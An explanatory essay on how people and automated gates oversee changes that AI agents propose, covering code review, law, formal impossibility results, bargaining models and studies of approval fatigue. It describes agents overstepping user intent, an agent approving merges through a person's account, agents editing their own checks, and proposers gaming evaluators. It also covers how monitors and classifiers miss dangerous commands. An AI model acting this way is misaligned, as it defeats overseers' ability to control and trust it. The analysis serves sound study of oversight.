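# What oversight can do beyond approve or reject for AI-proposed changes

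## What can an overseer do with a change that an AI proposes?

AI systems now propose changes to many things that people depend on, such as program code, customer records, running services and other AI systems. The overseer is the person, team or program with the authority to decide whether and how each change takes effect, and the proposer is the AI system that proposes it. In the simplest arrangement, a veto, the overseer can only approve a proposal as it stands or reject it.

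Most real overseers can do more than approve or reject a proposed change. They can rewrite it, ask the proposer to defend it, have it split into parts, try it on a few users first, or reverse it afterwards. Each of these kinds of action is an oversight channel. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) defines human oversight as people monitoring, validating, intervening in or overriding what an automated system does, which is broad enough to include most of these channels. How much the extra channels add to a plain veto is a separate question, and it is easier to think about with a concrete case.

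### A pull request at a payment service

A payment company, for example, charges customers' cards on behalf of shops. Its service sends a request to the bank, and if the bank takes too long to answer, the service stops waiting and the customer sees an error. An engineer asks a coding agent, an AI system that writes and tests software with little step-by-step direction, to make the service try again. The agent adds a loop that sends the request up to three times, tidies some neighbouring code and writes a few tests. It then submits the result as a pull request, a proposed code change that waits for review before it joins the project.

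The tests pass and the change looks sensible, but the retry will sometimes charge a customer twice, because the bank has already taken the money and only its reply has gone missing. The usual remedy, which the agent left out, is to attach a unique label to each payment so that the bank can recognise a repeat and ignore it.

A reviewer at the company now opens the diff, which shows the lines that the proposed version adds to and removes from the current one. None of the added lines looks wrong, because the fault is a missing line. This review is the gate, the point at which an overseer approves or rejects a change before it takes effect. Approval allows the merge, which makes the new lines part of the project's main version. The company then deploys that version to the machines that handle real payments. Many companies automate deployment, so the gate is often the last point at which anyone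 looks at the change.

Even ordinary code review lets an overseer do more than approve or reject a change. On the code-hosting platform GitHub, a reviewer can approve a proposal, request changes or just comment, and a project's administrators can require approval before merging. The reviewer can also ask questions about particular lines, or write an exact replacement that the author can apply with one click. If the author is Copilot, the platform's own coding agent, GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* describes how the reviewer can ask the agent for changes in a comment or push edits directly to its branch, the separate copy of the code that it works on. If the project requires approvals, they must come from someone other than the person who gave Copilot the task.

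The payments company Stripe works in much this way, on code that by its own account handles well over $1 trillion in payments a year. Stripe's *Minions* describes coding agents that run unattended. An engineer usually starts one from a chat message, and the agent works alone until it has a change ready for review. The agent gets at most two rounds of the company's full automated tests before the work returns to the engineer, who can give it further instructions, correct the code by hand, or open the pull request and ask a colleague to review it. Stripe counts more than 1,300 merged pull requests a week that agents wrote entirely and people reviewed. *Minions* gives people a larger role than Stripe's *Developer keynote*, which describes them as people who "just have to review and approve".

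The overseer can itself be an AI. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced that, from September 2026, Copilot's approval can count toward the number a project requires. The setting is off by default, administrators can limit it to certain files, and any new edit to the pull request cancels the approval. InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026) reports that PyTorch, an open-source machine-learning project, lets an AI reviewer approve its maintainers' pull requests. It also reports that Meta merges low-risk changes automatically after safety checks, a risk score and a review by a language model. Records do not always show whether a person or an AI approved a change. At one financial-technology startup, Manji's *Who Approved This?* (2026) found that 71 of 263 merges had no approval other than one an agent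 had submitted through a person's account.

### Changes other than code

Code changes are the best studied and in some ways the easiest to oversee, because they come with a readable diff, a natural pause before the merge and a stored copy of the old version. Three other kinds of change each lack at least one of these.

An agent may act on live data, for example by correcting customer records, deleting files or issuing refunds. These actions take effect at once unless someone has added an approval step, typically a prompt that asks a user to confirm. According to Mitchell and colleagues, agents may silently edit or delete files and make unauthorised financial transactions. A backup can restore a deleted record, but it can't recover money that has left the company.

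An AI system may also propose an update to a deployed model, such as new weights for a model that flags fraudulent payments. This update has a diff, but the diff is a very long list of changed weights, and no reviewer can tell from it which customers' payments the new model will flag. The overseer has to judge the update by how the model behaves, first in tests and then in use.

The last kind is a change that an AI makes to itself: to its own instructions, stored memory, tools or training. The altered system then produces the next proposal, so a mistake in review can affect the quality of every later proposal. Ordinary software projects already have a milder form of this problem, since an agent can propose edits to the automated checks that run on its own work. When Copilot pushes a change, GitHub by default doesn't run those checks until a person allows it. GitHub also tells reviewers to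 be especially alert to edits in the folder that defines the checks.

### Before, during and after

The channels act at different times. Some give the overseer more options, some provide information, and others reduce the damage a mistake can do. The table shows how each applies to the retry loop.

| Channel | When it acts | What it mainly gives | In the payment case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve or reject | Before the change takes effect | The basic choice | Let the retry loop through, or block it |
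| Edit or send back | Before | A wider choice | Add the missing payment label, or tell the agent to add it |
| Demand a justification | Before | Information | Ask what happens if the bank took the money but its reply was lost |
| Demand smaller changes | Before | Information, and some choice | Get the tidying-up and the retry loop as separate pull requests |
| Staged deployment | During | Less damage, and some information | Run the new code on 1% of payments and watch for duplicates |
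| Rollback | After | Less damage | Restore the old code, then refund the double charges separately |

Timing matters because the evidence about a change improves once harm has occurred. Before deployment, the reviewer has the diff, the test results and any justification the agent gives. An hour after deployment, the company may have much better evidence, such as a list of customers who were charged twice.

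*Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar range of activities in human-AI work generally. People check outputs, request explanations, adapt what the system produces, intervene when it malfunctions and take over manually. The paper also cites four conditions for effective oversight from earlier research. Overseers need epistemic access (enough knowledge of the system and of the effects of their interventions), causal power (the ability to change the outcome), self-control (command of their own actions, which fatigue or threats can weaken) and fitting intentions (the motivation to do the job properly).

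In the payment case, a reviewer can meet one of the first two conditions without the other. A reviewer who has the causal power to block a change but does not think of the lost reply will still approve the one that causes the double charge. The power to edit doesn't help either, since people only correct faults they have noticed. A justification or a smaller diff might reveal the fault. Staged deployment and rollback do not depend on anyone spotting the fault in advance, but someone still has to notice the duplicate charges once they begin, and the harm has to be something the company can stop or repair.

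Limiting damage can even make some gates unnecessary. Stripe's agents work on isolated machines that have no real user data and no access to the live payment service, so the company lets them act there without asking for confirmation. A human reviews the finished change when it is ready to leave the machine. This saves the overseer's attention for the final review, where it is needed because even experienced developers tend to assume that code is correct once it passes its tests. It also reduces what Mitchell and colleagues call "approval fatigue", where people who face prompt after prompt stop looking closely at what they approve.

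### What European law lists

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act also gives overseers more than a veto. The current text, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to supply high-risk AI systems in a form that lets overseers decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output. Overseers must also be able to intervene in the system's operation or halt it in a safe state, with a "stop" button or something similar. Disregarding an output amounts to rejecting it, while overriding replaces it with another decision and reversing undoes it after the fact.

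Under the same paragraph, overseers should be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output correctly and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on what a machine produces. These provisions apply "as appropriate and proportionate", which leaves providers considerable discretion. The article does not call for smaller proposals or staged release. It mentions tools for interpreting an output but does not require the system to justify one. These omissions are understandable because the drafters had in mind systems that produce decisions about people, such as a score or an identification, more than systems that rewrite software.

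Article 14 does not apply yet. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed it. It will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the stand-alone uses named in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU product-safety law. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same dates. Systems already on the market by those dates are covered only if their design later changes significantly, but providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

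The retry loop would probably fall outside Article 14 even then. The stand-alone uses that the National Law Review mentions include employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, but not writing software. Financial regulation applies more directly to a payment company in the EU. Article 17 of the technical rules under the European Union's law on digital resilience in finance covers all changes to a financial firm's software, whoever or whatever wrote them. The people who approve a change must be independent of those who request and implement it. Besides approving the change, the firm must test it, document its purpose and expected outcomes, and have procedures for aborting it or recovering from it. For emergency changes, the firm must have a way to re-assess and approve them after they are implemented.

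### What a proposal is worth

A simple formula makes it possible to compare the channels:

Value per proposal = (1 − h)(1 − a)G − h·m·L − c

Here h is the share of proposals that are harmful, and 1 − h is the share that are good. The overseer wrongly rejects a share a of the good proposals (the false rejection rate) and approves a share m of the harmful ones (the miss rate). Each approved good proposal brings a gain G, and each approved harmful one causes a loss L. Every review causes a loss c, whatever the verdict, and a rejected proposal brings no other gain or loss.

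Take h = 0.05, a = 0.05, m = 0.6, G = 1, L = 40 and c = 0.1. These numbers are illustrative. They describe an agent that is right 19 times out of 20, a reviewer who misses more than half of the harmful changes, and a harmful change that costs as much as 40 good ones bring in. The value per proposal is then

0.95 × 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 0.6 × 40 − 0.1 = 0.9025 − 1.2 − 0.1 = −0.3975

Over a thousand proposals, the company gains about 900 units from good changes, loses 1,200 to the 30 harmful ones that get through, and spends 100 on review. It ends up roughly 400 units worse off than if it had never used the agent.

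The gate is still useful. If the company merged every proposal unread, a and c would fall to zero and m would rise to 1, for a value of 0.95 − 2 = −1.05 per proposal. Review improves on that by about 0.65, but rejecting every proposal unread would be better still, with a value of exactly zero.

Ending false rejections altogether raises the baseline value only to −0.35, and eliminating review time as well raises it to −0.25. To break even with everything else unchanged, the company would need to cut the miss rate from 0.6 to about 0.40, the loss per harmful change from 40 to about 27, or the share of proposed changes that are harmful from 5% to about 3.4%. With these numbers, the channels to look at first are those that help the overseer notice faults or reduce the harm that faults do. This conclusion depends on a large L, the loss per harmful change. If L were only 5, the baseline value would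 be about +0.65, and false rejections and review time would deserve more of the attention.

The formula needs an extra term for editing, because an overseer can repair a harmful proposal and turn it into a gain. It also treats m and c as independent, although a reviewer usually has to spend longer to miss less. Because the formula multiplies averages, h·m·L understates the true loss if the faults that are hardest to see also do the most harm, as may well be the case with a missing payment label. Finally, it keeps h fixed from one proposal to the next, which is a fair assumption for a retry loop but a poor one for an AI that changes itself.

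## What can approve-or-reject guarantee in theory?

If the payment company's veto never made a mistake, its miss rate and false rejection rate would both be zero, and the value of each proposal would rise from about −0.40 to +0.85 with the illustrative numbers above. But computability theory, the study of what programs can and cannot work out, rules out an automated gate that judges every possible change correctly. And in a model from political science, an overseer that judges every proposal correctly can still end up no better off than if it had rejected them all.

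### Programs, scores and gates

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) treats self-improvement as a series of replacements. At each step, the proposer offers a program q to replace the current program p. Each program has a true score, J(p) or J(q), which measures how well it does its job. J may be uncomputable, meaning that no procedure can work it out in every case. This suits real software, because the quality of a payment service, for example, depends on everything it will ever do, including in situations nobody has tested.

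The gate is a procedure V that reads both programs and returns 1 to approve the replacement or 0 to reject it. V must be a program that always finishes with an answer. Test suites and automated code reviewers both fit. An update counts as an improvement only if J(q) > J(p), so one that leaves the score unchanged does not qualify.

- The gate is sound if V(p, q) = 1 always implies J(q) > J(p). It never approves a change that is not an improvement.
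- The gate is complete if J(q) > J(p) always implies V(p, q) = 1. It never rejects a change that is one.

Whatever the proposer sends, a sound gate has a miss rate of zero and a complete gate has a false rejection rate of zero. Theorem 1 of the paper is that no gate can be both sound and complete. This holds even for a very simple score J, which is 1 if the program outputs 1 on input 0, and 0 if it outputs anything else or runs forever.

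### A change that is good only if the gate rejects it

Suppose that a sound and complete gate V did exist. Take as the current system a program p that outputs 0, so that J(p) = 0. Then write a candidate q that does the following when given the input 0:

1. Run the gate V on the pair (p, q).
2. If V approves, output 0.
3. If V rejects, output 1.

In step 1, the candidate has to refer to its own code. Kleene's recursion theorem, a standard result, guarantees that such programs exist, even though the self-reference looks circular. The theorem is also why a program can print its own source code without reading it from a file.

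Because V always finishes, q does too. If V approves q, then q outputs 0 and J(q) = 0, which is no better than J(p). V has then approved a change that is not an improvement, so it is unsound. If V rejects q, then q outputs 1 and J(q) = 1. V has then rejected an improvement, so it is incomplete. V must either approve or reject q, so it cannot be both sound and complete.

Suppose the payment company's agent submits a retry function that contains a copy of the automated reviewer. When the function runs, it first runs the copy on its own pull request. The reviewer is wrong either way, because the function charges customers twice if the verdict is "approve" and would charge them correctly if the verdict is "reject".

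The argument extends beyond the simple score to any J that depends only on what a program does, not on how its code is written, as long as some program scores higher than another. Moser and colleagues acknowledge that Theorem 1 is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem. That theorem, from the early 1950s, states that no program can correctly answer a yes-or-no question about the behaviour of every program, unless the answer is the same for all of them. Once p is fixed, "is q better than p?" is a question of that kind. Moser and colleagues add an explicit candidate that uses the gate's own verdict to make that verdict wrong, which they regard as the formal counterpart of a proposer learning to game its evaluator. They have also written Theorems 1 to 3 in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof.

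### Choosing from a list of proposals

Suppose a gate only has to search a list of proposals and return one improvement whenever the list contains one, instead of judging every candidate. It can also read the code of the generator that produces the list. Such a searcher is sound if whatever it returns is an improvement, and weakly complete if it always returns something when the list contains an improvement.

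Theorem 2 rules this out as well. The counterexample is a generator that lists a candidate q first and the current program p in every later place. The candidate q runs the searcher on this generator, then outputs 0 if the searcher returns q and 1 otherwise. If the searcher returns q, then q outputs 0 and is not an improvement. If it returns p, it has also failed, because p is not an improvement on itself. If it reports that it found nothing, then q outputs 1, and the searcher has missed a real improvement.

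Rice's theorem does not directly imply this result, because it concerns classifying programs and does not cover finding one good example when the generator's code is available. The result means that an overseer cannot restore the lost guarantee by asking an AI for ten versions of a change and letting an automated judge pick the best.

### Random, hidden and changing gates

Real gates are more complicated than V. A language model that reviews code may give different verdicts on different runs, its weights may be secret, and it may remember earlier proposals. Theorem 1 still applies to gates with these features.

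Theorem 1 also rules out gates that flip coins, provided they finish on every sequence of flips. Suppose such a gate approves every improvement with probability at least 2/3 and every other change with probability at most 1/3. A program that uses no randomness could then follow every sequence, add up the exact probability of approval, and approve whenever it is at least one half. That program would be a sound and complete gate, which Theorem 1 shows is impossible.

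Hiding the gate's code stops the proposer from deliberately writing the bad candidate, but that candidate still exists. Secrecy also becomes less effective as the proposer sees more approvals and rejections, because it can learn to predict them. Hiding the gate guarantees nothing, but it may still be worthwhile because a company cares more about whether the agent will find the bad candidate than about whether one exists.

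Theorem 1 applies to a gate with memory because, at any given moment, the gate is in a particular state. Some candidate defeats the gate in that state, and changing the state only changes which candidate does.

### What a time limit restores

These proofs need programs that can run with no time limit. In practice, tests have time limits and agents submit a finite number of proposals. Theorem 3 shows that under those conditions a sound and weakly complete searcher does exist, though only for a weaker score.

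The searcher uses brute force. It sets limits on the number of steps each program can run (T), the number of proposals, and the time spent generating each proposal. It runs the current program for up to T steps and gives it a measured score of 1 if it outputs 1 within that limit, and 0 otherwise. It then scores each proposal the same way and returns the first that scores higher than the current program. The limits can vary from case to case, as long as the searcher can calculate them in advance.

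The trick behind Theorems 1 and 2 fails here because the candidate runs out of time. To contradict the searcher's verdict, the candidate has to run the searcher inside itself. The searcher spends up to T steps on each program it tests, so a full run takes more than the T steps the candidate is allowed, and the candidate gets a measured score of 0.

The searcher guarantees an improvement in the measured score, which Moser and colleagues show can be far from a true improvement. Suppose there are four tasks. The true score counts the tasks a program eventually gets right, and the measured score counts only those it gets right within the time limit. The current program, p₀, solves all four tasks but takes too long on each. Two updates follow.

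| Program | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Measured score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p₀ | right, but late | right, but late | right, but late | right, but late | 0 | 4 |
| p₁ | right, in time | right, but late | right, but late | wrong | 1 | 3 |
| p₂ | right, in time | right, in time | wrong | wrong | 2 | 2 |

Each update speeds up one task and breaks another. The measured score rises from 0 to 1 to 2, so the gate approves both updates, but the true score falls from 4 to 3 to 2. With 2k tasks instead of four, k updates of this kind would lift the measured score to k and cut the true score in half.

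This example involves no attempt to deceive the gate. Something similar could happen at the payment company if its tests timed out after five seconds. A payment that clears in eight seconds would count as a failure, so an update could raise the test score by speeding up payments at some banks and dropping the slow banks. A later evaluation with a longer time limit would reveal the loss.

In the table, the true score can never drop below the measured one, because every task solved in time is also a task solved. The two are equal by p₂, so any further rise in the measured score would have to raise the true score too. This guarantee holds only because a time limit can miss successes but never counts a failure as a success. Tests that pass faulty code, as the tests for the retry loop did, count failures as successes, so the true score can fall to zero while the measured score climbs.

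### How much the worst case matters

Theorems 1 and 2 are worst-case results. They show that every automated gate is wrong about some change, but not how often an actual proposer will submit such a change. A gate could fail on infinitely many strange programs and still be right about every pull request the company ever receives.

A gate can be sound or complete, but not both. Either property is trivial by itself, since a gate that rejects everything is sound and one that approves everything is complete. In the payment example, those two policies were worth zero and −1.05 per proposal, so neither property alone makes a gate useful. A more useful compromise is a gate that approves only changes that come with a proof it can check. This gate is sound but rejects some real improvements.

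The theorems do not apply to a gate that consults a human, because a person is not a computable procedure in the sense the proofs require, but this does not mean that people do better.

Another response is to restrict what the proposer may build. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, accept that no one can check an arbitrary AI model for alignment, and recommend building systems that are guaranteed to halt from a finite set of proven operations. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, objects that this lets an overseer check one fixed system but gives no general assurance about what that system turns itself into next. The objection is strongest against a certificate issued once and meant to last. An overseer who inspects each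 new version has the easier task of checking one finite system at a time, although Gumbau Mezquita also points out that even this can take an impractical amount of computation.

### The cost of being strict

Even without trick candidates, a gate that has to keep its errors very rare will reject most good changes. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (Scrivens, 2026) considers a system that proposes updates to itself indefinitely. The gate cannot separate safe updates from unsafe ones perfectly, because the features it uses to classify them overlap. The goal is to keep the expected total number of harmful approvals finite while the number of approved improvements grows without limit.

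The difficulty comes from an inequality that links the two error rates at each step:

1 − a ≤ C · m^β

Here m is the miss rate, 1 − a is the share of good updates that the gate approves, C depends on how much the two groups overlap, and β lies between 0 and 1. Suppose the gate becomes stricter over time, so that its miss rate at step n is 1/n². The miss rates then add up to about 1.64, which is finite as required. But if β is 0.75, the approval rate for good updates is at most C/n^1.5, so the approval rates add up to at most about 2.6C. On average, the gate therefore approves only a limited number of improvements, after which the system effectively stops improving.

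This argument covers miss rates that shrink like a power of n, or faster. Some slower schedules avoid it, but a limit for finite runs covers those too. In Scrivens's worked case, the scores of good and harmful updates form two equal bell curves one standard deviation apart. A gate strict enough to approve one in a million harmful updates would approve about 87 in a million good ones. A sound verifier, which approves only what it can prove safe, could approve about 500,000 in a million good ones.

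Few companies need a promise that holds forever, and over a short run the same trade-off can work in the overseer's favour. Suppose that the payment reviewer's judgements also follow two equal bell curves. A miss rate of 0.6 and a false rejection rate of 0.05 put the curves about 1.4 standard deviations apart. If the reviewer keeps the same skill but becomes more suspicious, the best balance is a miss rate of about 0.11 and a false rejection rate of about 0.44. The value per proposal is then

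0.95 × 0.56 × 1 − 0.05 × 0.11 × 40 − 0.1 = 0.532 − 0.22 − 0.1 ≈ 0.21

A stricter reviewer turns the company's loss of about 0.40 per proposal into a gain of about 0.21, even though nearly half of the agent's good changes are rejected. This assumes that the reviewer can become stricter at will and that rejecting a good change loses only the value of that change. Still, the result suggests that an overseer whose only power is a veto should use it freely when harmful changes do a lot of damage.

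### When every verdict is right

Suppose now that the overseer never makes a mistake and can tell exactly how much it would gain or lose from each proposal. The value of its veto then depends on which proposals it receives.

Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, studied approve-or-reject decisions in local budget votes. An official, whom they call the agenda setter, proposes a level of spending, and voters can only approve or reject it. If they reject it, spending goes to a fallback level set in advance by law. The setter wants to spend as much as possible and knows what the voters want, so the setter proposes the largest budget that a majority will still prefer to the fallback.

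*Delegation in Veto Bargaining* (Kartik, Kleiner and Van Weelden, 2021) uses a version with a single overseer, which is easier to apply here. Outcomes lie along a line, with the status quo at 0, the proposer's ideal at 1, and the overseer's ideal somewhere between, say at 0.3. The line could represent how much of the payment code a change rewrites. The reviewer wants a contained fix, while the agent leans towards replacing the whole module, perhaps because its training rewarded ambitious rewrites.

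The overseer's loss from an outcome x is its squared distance from the ideal, (x − 0.3)². Leaving the code alone gives a loss of 0.3² = 0.09. A change at 0.7 would give a loss of 0.4² = 0.16, so the overseer would reject it. A change at 0.6 gives a loss of 0.3² = 0.09, the same as the status quo, and in the model an indifferent overseer approves. (If it rejected the change, the proposer could offer 0.59 instead, with nearly the same result.) The proposer therefore offers 0.6, and the overseer approves it but is no better off than under the status quo.

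More generally, an overseer whose ideal is v gets an offer of 2v if v is below one half, and 1 otherwise. An overseer at 0.8 would get 1 and be much better off than with an outcome of 0, because its ideal is close to the proposer's.

The veto still benefits the overseer at 0.3. Without it, the proposer would impose its own ideal of 1, and the overseer's loss would be 0.49 instead of 0.09. But the overseer cannot use the veto to obtain the outcome at 0.3, which it likes best and which the proposer also prefers to the status quo. An overseer with the power to edit could write that version itself.

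Romer and Rosenthal were most interested in the fallback. The worse it is for voters, the more the setter can extract from them. They proposed testing this on school budgets in Oregon, where the fallback depended on what each district had spent in 1916. Districts with a low fallback should spend more, because voters who reject the budget could be left with almost nothing for their schools.

The same applies to the payment company. If the service is failing and leaving the code alone would mean a loss of 0.25 for the overseer, the overseer will accept any proposal up to 0.8. If the loss would be 0.49 or more, the proposer can get its whole rewrite approved. If the current version works well enough that the loss would be only 0.01, the most the proposer can get is 0.4. A veto is therefore weakest during an outage, when an overseer may feel it has to approve whatever fix is proposed.

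### What the model assumes about the proposer

The result at 0.6 depends on a proposer with different aims, which knows what the overseer will accept and makes a single offer.

The difference between the proposer's aims and the overseer's matters most. If the proposer's ideal is 0.3, it offers 0.3 and the problem disappears. If its ideal is 0.4, it offers 0.4, and the overseer's loss is only 0.01, so the overseer gets 0.08 of the 0.09 it could have gained. The gain shrinks to nothing only when the proposer's ideal is 0.6 or beyond. The model can apply to an AI without desires in any rich sense, if the AI leans steadily towards larger changes than the overseer wants.

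A proposer that doesn't know the overseer's ideal risks rejection, so it accommodates the overseer more. Kartik and colleagues find conditions under which the proposer's best plan is to let the overseer choose anything between 0 and 1. One such condition is that the proposer thinks lower ideals are more likely than higher ones. The overseer whose ideal is 0.3 would then get exactly what it wants. An agent that has learned a reviewer's habits from hundreds of earlier verdicts is less likely to offer that much choice.

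Repeated offers have less predictable effects. An overseer can reject an acceptable proposal in the hope of a better one, and the proposer can learn from the rejection. *Sequential Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (Ali, Kartik and Kleiner, 2022) shows that such bargaining can have different equilibria. In some, the proposer concedes quickly and the outcome is close to the overseer's ideal. In others, the proposer does about as well as if it could commit to its whole strategy in advance.

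The model also assumes that the overseer understands what it is voting on, which is often not the case with a long diff. *The Cherry-Picking Trap* (Ali, Mihm and Siga, 2026) drops this assumption. In its example, the proposer privately knows of several workable changes and proposes one. Each change is worth x to the proposer and 2 − x to the overseer, where x is drawn from an exponential distribution with mean 1. About 86% of the possible changes would benefit both sides.

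An overseer who can never evaluate a proposal should expect the proposer to choose the change with the largest x. If there are K changes to choose from, the largest x averages 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K. With three changes this is about 1.83, so the overseer still gains 0.17 on average by approving. With four it is about 2.08, and the overseer does better to reject everything, so giving the proposer the extra option makes agreement impossible.

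Suppose the overseer understands the proposal a quarter of the time and the proposer has eight changes to choose from. The proposer then puts forward a mutually beneficial change in about 84% of cases, because it might be caught if it didn't. But an overseer who cannot evaluate the proposal approves it only 17% of the time, because if it approved more often, the proposer would cherry-pick more often. Overall, 34% of proposals pass. Both sides would do better if someone drew one of the eight changes at random: the overseer's average gain would rise from 0.10 to 1.03 and the proposer's from 0.58 to 0.90. The overseer also gains whenever it becomes more likely to understand the proposal. Up to a point, the proposer gains too, because more of its good proposals pass.

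This overseer thinks carefully and strategically about why the proposer chose this change over the others. A tired reviewer who trusts passing tests will make the opposite mistake and approve too much.

### A perfect gate with poor proposals

Language models have played a version of the agenda-setter game. In *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, Ali (2026) had copies of Qwen3-Next-80B represent three groups with different interests. One representative asked for a particular plan, another chose the single plan to put to a vote, and any of the three could veto it. In one game, a veto would leave the groups with 41, 42 and 42 points. The second group's representative asked for a plan that gave them 51, 58 and 60, but the proposer put forward one that gave them 77, 33 and 71. The second group's representative vetoed it, and all three groups got the fallback.

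Across 120 runs of 60 such games, the voters blocked all 83 offers that would have left one group with fewer points and approved all 37 that benefited everyone. In the terms of the computability results, this gate was both sound and complete on every proposal it received. But fewer than a third of the runs ended in agreement, even though every game included two plans that would have left all three groups better off.

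These proposers did worse than the theoretical agenda setter, who would have found the most profitable plan that everyone could accept. In the game above, that plan's payoffs were 57, 47 and 50. When the proposer was shown only the payoffs and a reminder that it needed three yes votes, 6 of the 60 games ended in agreement. When it was also shown how many groups would gain from each plan, 31 did. In an earlier experiment with another model, GPT-4.1, all 24 runs in which the groups' interests coincided ended with the best plan.

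The games were small, with known payoffs and the same model in every role, so the percentages may not carry over to code review. But the games do show that a correct verdict doesn't guarantee the best result. In the game that ended at the fallback, the second representative's veto saved its group 9 points, but the plan it had asked for would have brought 16 more.

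## How well do people approve and reject in practice?

The voters in those games could see exactly what each plan was worth to them. People who oversee an AI agent have to work that out from a command or a diff, sometimes hundreds of times a day. It is hard to measure how well they do this because most records of their decisions don't show whether the decisions were right.

### Approval rates

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, traditionally asks its user for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. Anthropic takes the high approval rate as a sign that many people approve prompts by reflex. This is part of its case for auto mode, in which an AI classifier decides which commands may run.

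But an approval rate of 97% is not in itself a sign of carelessness. In the terms of the payment example, the approval rate depends on three things:

Approval rate = (1 − h)(1 − a) + h·m

Suppose that 5 in every 1,000 approval prompts are for harmful commands. One user reads every prompt and rejects all 5, along with 25 harmless commands, perhaps because there was a better way to do the job. Another user rejects 30 harmless commands for similar reasons and approves all 5 harmful ones. Both users approve 97% of prompts, but the first has a miss rate of 0 and the second has a miss rate of 1. When so few commands are harmful, even changing the miss rate from 0 to 1 moves the approval rate by only half a percentage point. A user who never made a mistake would approve 99.5% of prompts.

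The assumption that nearly all prompts are harmless is realistic. Anthropic's earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the company's classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions.

Plans are different because a plan can be safe and still not be what the user wanted. Rejecting one also wastes little work, since the agent hasn't carried it out yet. The 39% shows that users don't approve everything the agent proposes, but it doesn't show that they reject the right plans.

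### A planted command

Measuring a miss rate requires knowing in advance which proposals are harmful. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the vendor was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous ran if the tester approved it.

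Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. Anthropic's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including 800 that the testers approved. Of the 116 commands the classifier allowed, testers refused 6, or about 5%. Adding the testers as a second check after the classifier would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

The testers also did worse as sessions went on, while the classifier's block rate stayed flat. The testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts.

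Anthropic published these figures about its own product, in the post announcing that the product would become the default. The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose by approving. A developer whose database is at risk might look more closely, though months of harmless prompts could make that developer less careful. Anthropic does not report whether the vendor chose the timing of the planted command at random, so part of the decline may reflect differences between testers who got through many prompts and those who did not.

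The test also suited the classifier, which is meant to block plainly dangerous commands. Even so, 11% of the planted commands would have got through, as the software developer Simon Willison pointed out on his blog. The classifier also missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, mostly because it treated a loosely related instruction, such as "clean up the PR", as consent for something more drastic. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

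Anthropic also had a model grade real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. The model classified 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode as involving serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for. This comparison avoids the artificial setting, but users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work.

People have done much better in other experiments. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) recruited 113 people without a professional software background to supervise an agent through a simulated day. The agent attempted 18 actions, such as spending money or deleting something, and 7 of them went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who decided on each action individually refused about 60% of those 7.

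In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), participants who saw a conventional approval prompt refused 45% of unsafe requests. Bad proposals were common in both experiments, at 7 in 18 in Yan's and half in the other, whereas Anthropic's had a single planted command per session. People may be worse at catching rare faults, which would be a problem for anyone overseeing an agent that is nearly always right. But the participants, tasks and prompt wording also differed, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of rarity.

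How well people decide depends on the prompt they see. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, people approved 55.0% of unsafe requests with the conventional prompt and 24.2% with one organised around consequences. Approval of legitimate requests also fell, from 91.7% to 85.8%. With the payment company's other numbers unchanged, these changes would raise the value per proposal from about −0.33 to +0.23. Most of the drop in unsafe approvals came from giving people more information. A plain chronological log with the same facts reduced unsafe approvals to 32.5%, and the difference between the log and the consequence prompt could be due to chance.

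### Approval fatigue

The decline over a session fits the approval fatigue that Mitchell and colleagues describe. Even a diligent person may start to read less closely, because if 199 of every 200 prompts are harmless, a close reading almost never changes the verdict and takes time away from their own work.

The value formula gives a rough idea of when a prompt is still worth showing. The harm it prevents has to exceed the good work it blocks plus the time it takes:

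h(1 − m)L > (1 − h)aG + c

Suppose again that 5 prompts in 1,000 are harmful, that users wrongly reject 3% of harmless commands, and that G is 1 and c is 0.1. The right-hand side is then about 0.13. If users catch 17% of harmful commands, as the testers did early in a session, prompting is worthwhile only when the harm from a harmful command is at least 150 times the benefit of a good one. At the 5% catch rate after 50 prompts, the threshold rises to about 520 times. Deleting a production database would easily exceed both thresholds, while overwriting a scratch file would reach neither, so it makes little sense to ask about both in the same way.

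Many users respond to frequent permission prompts by switching them off. Anthropic reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval. Many of these rules cover programs that can execute almost any code, so in practice they permit nearly everything. A quarter of interactive sessions start with all permission checks bypassed.

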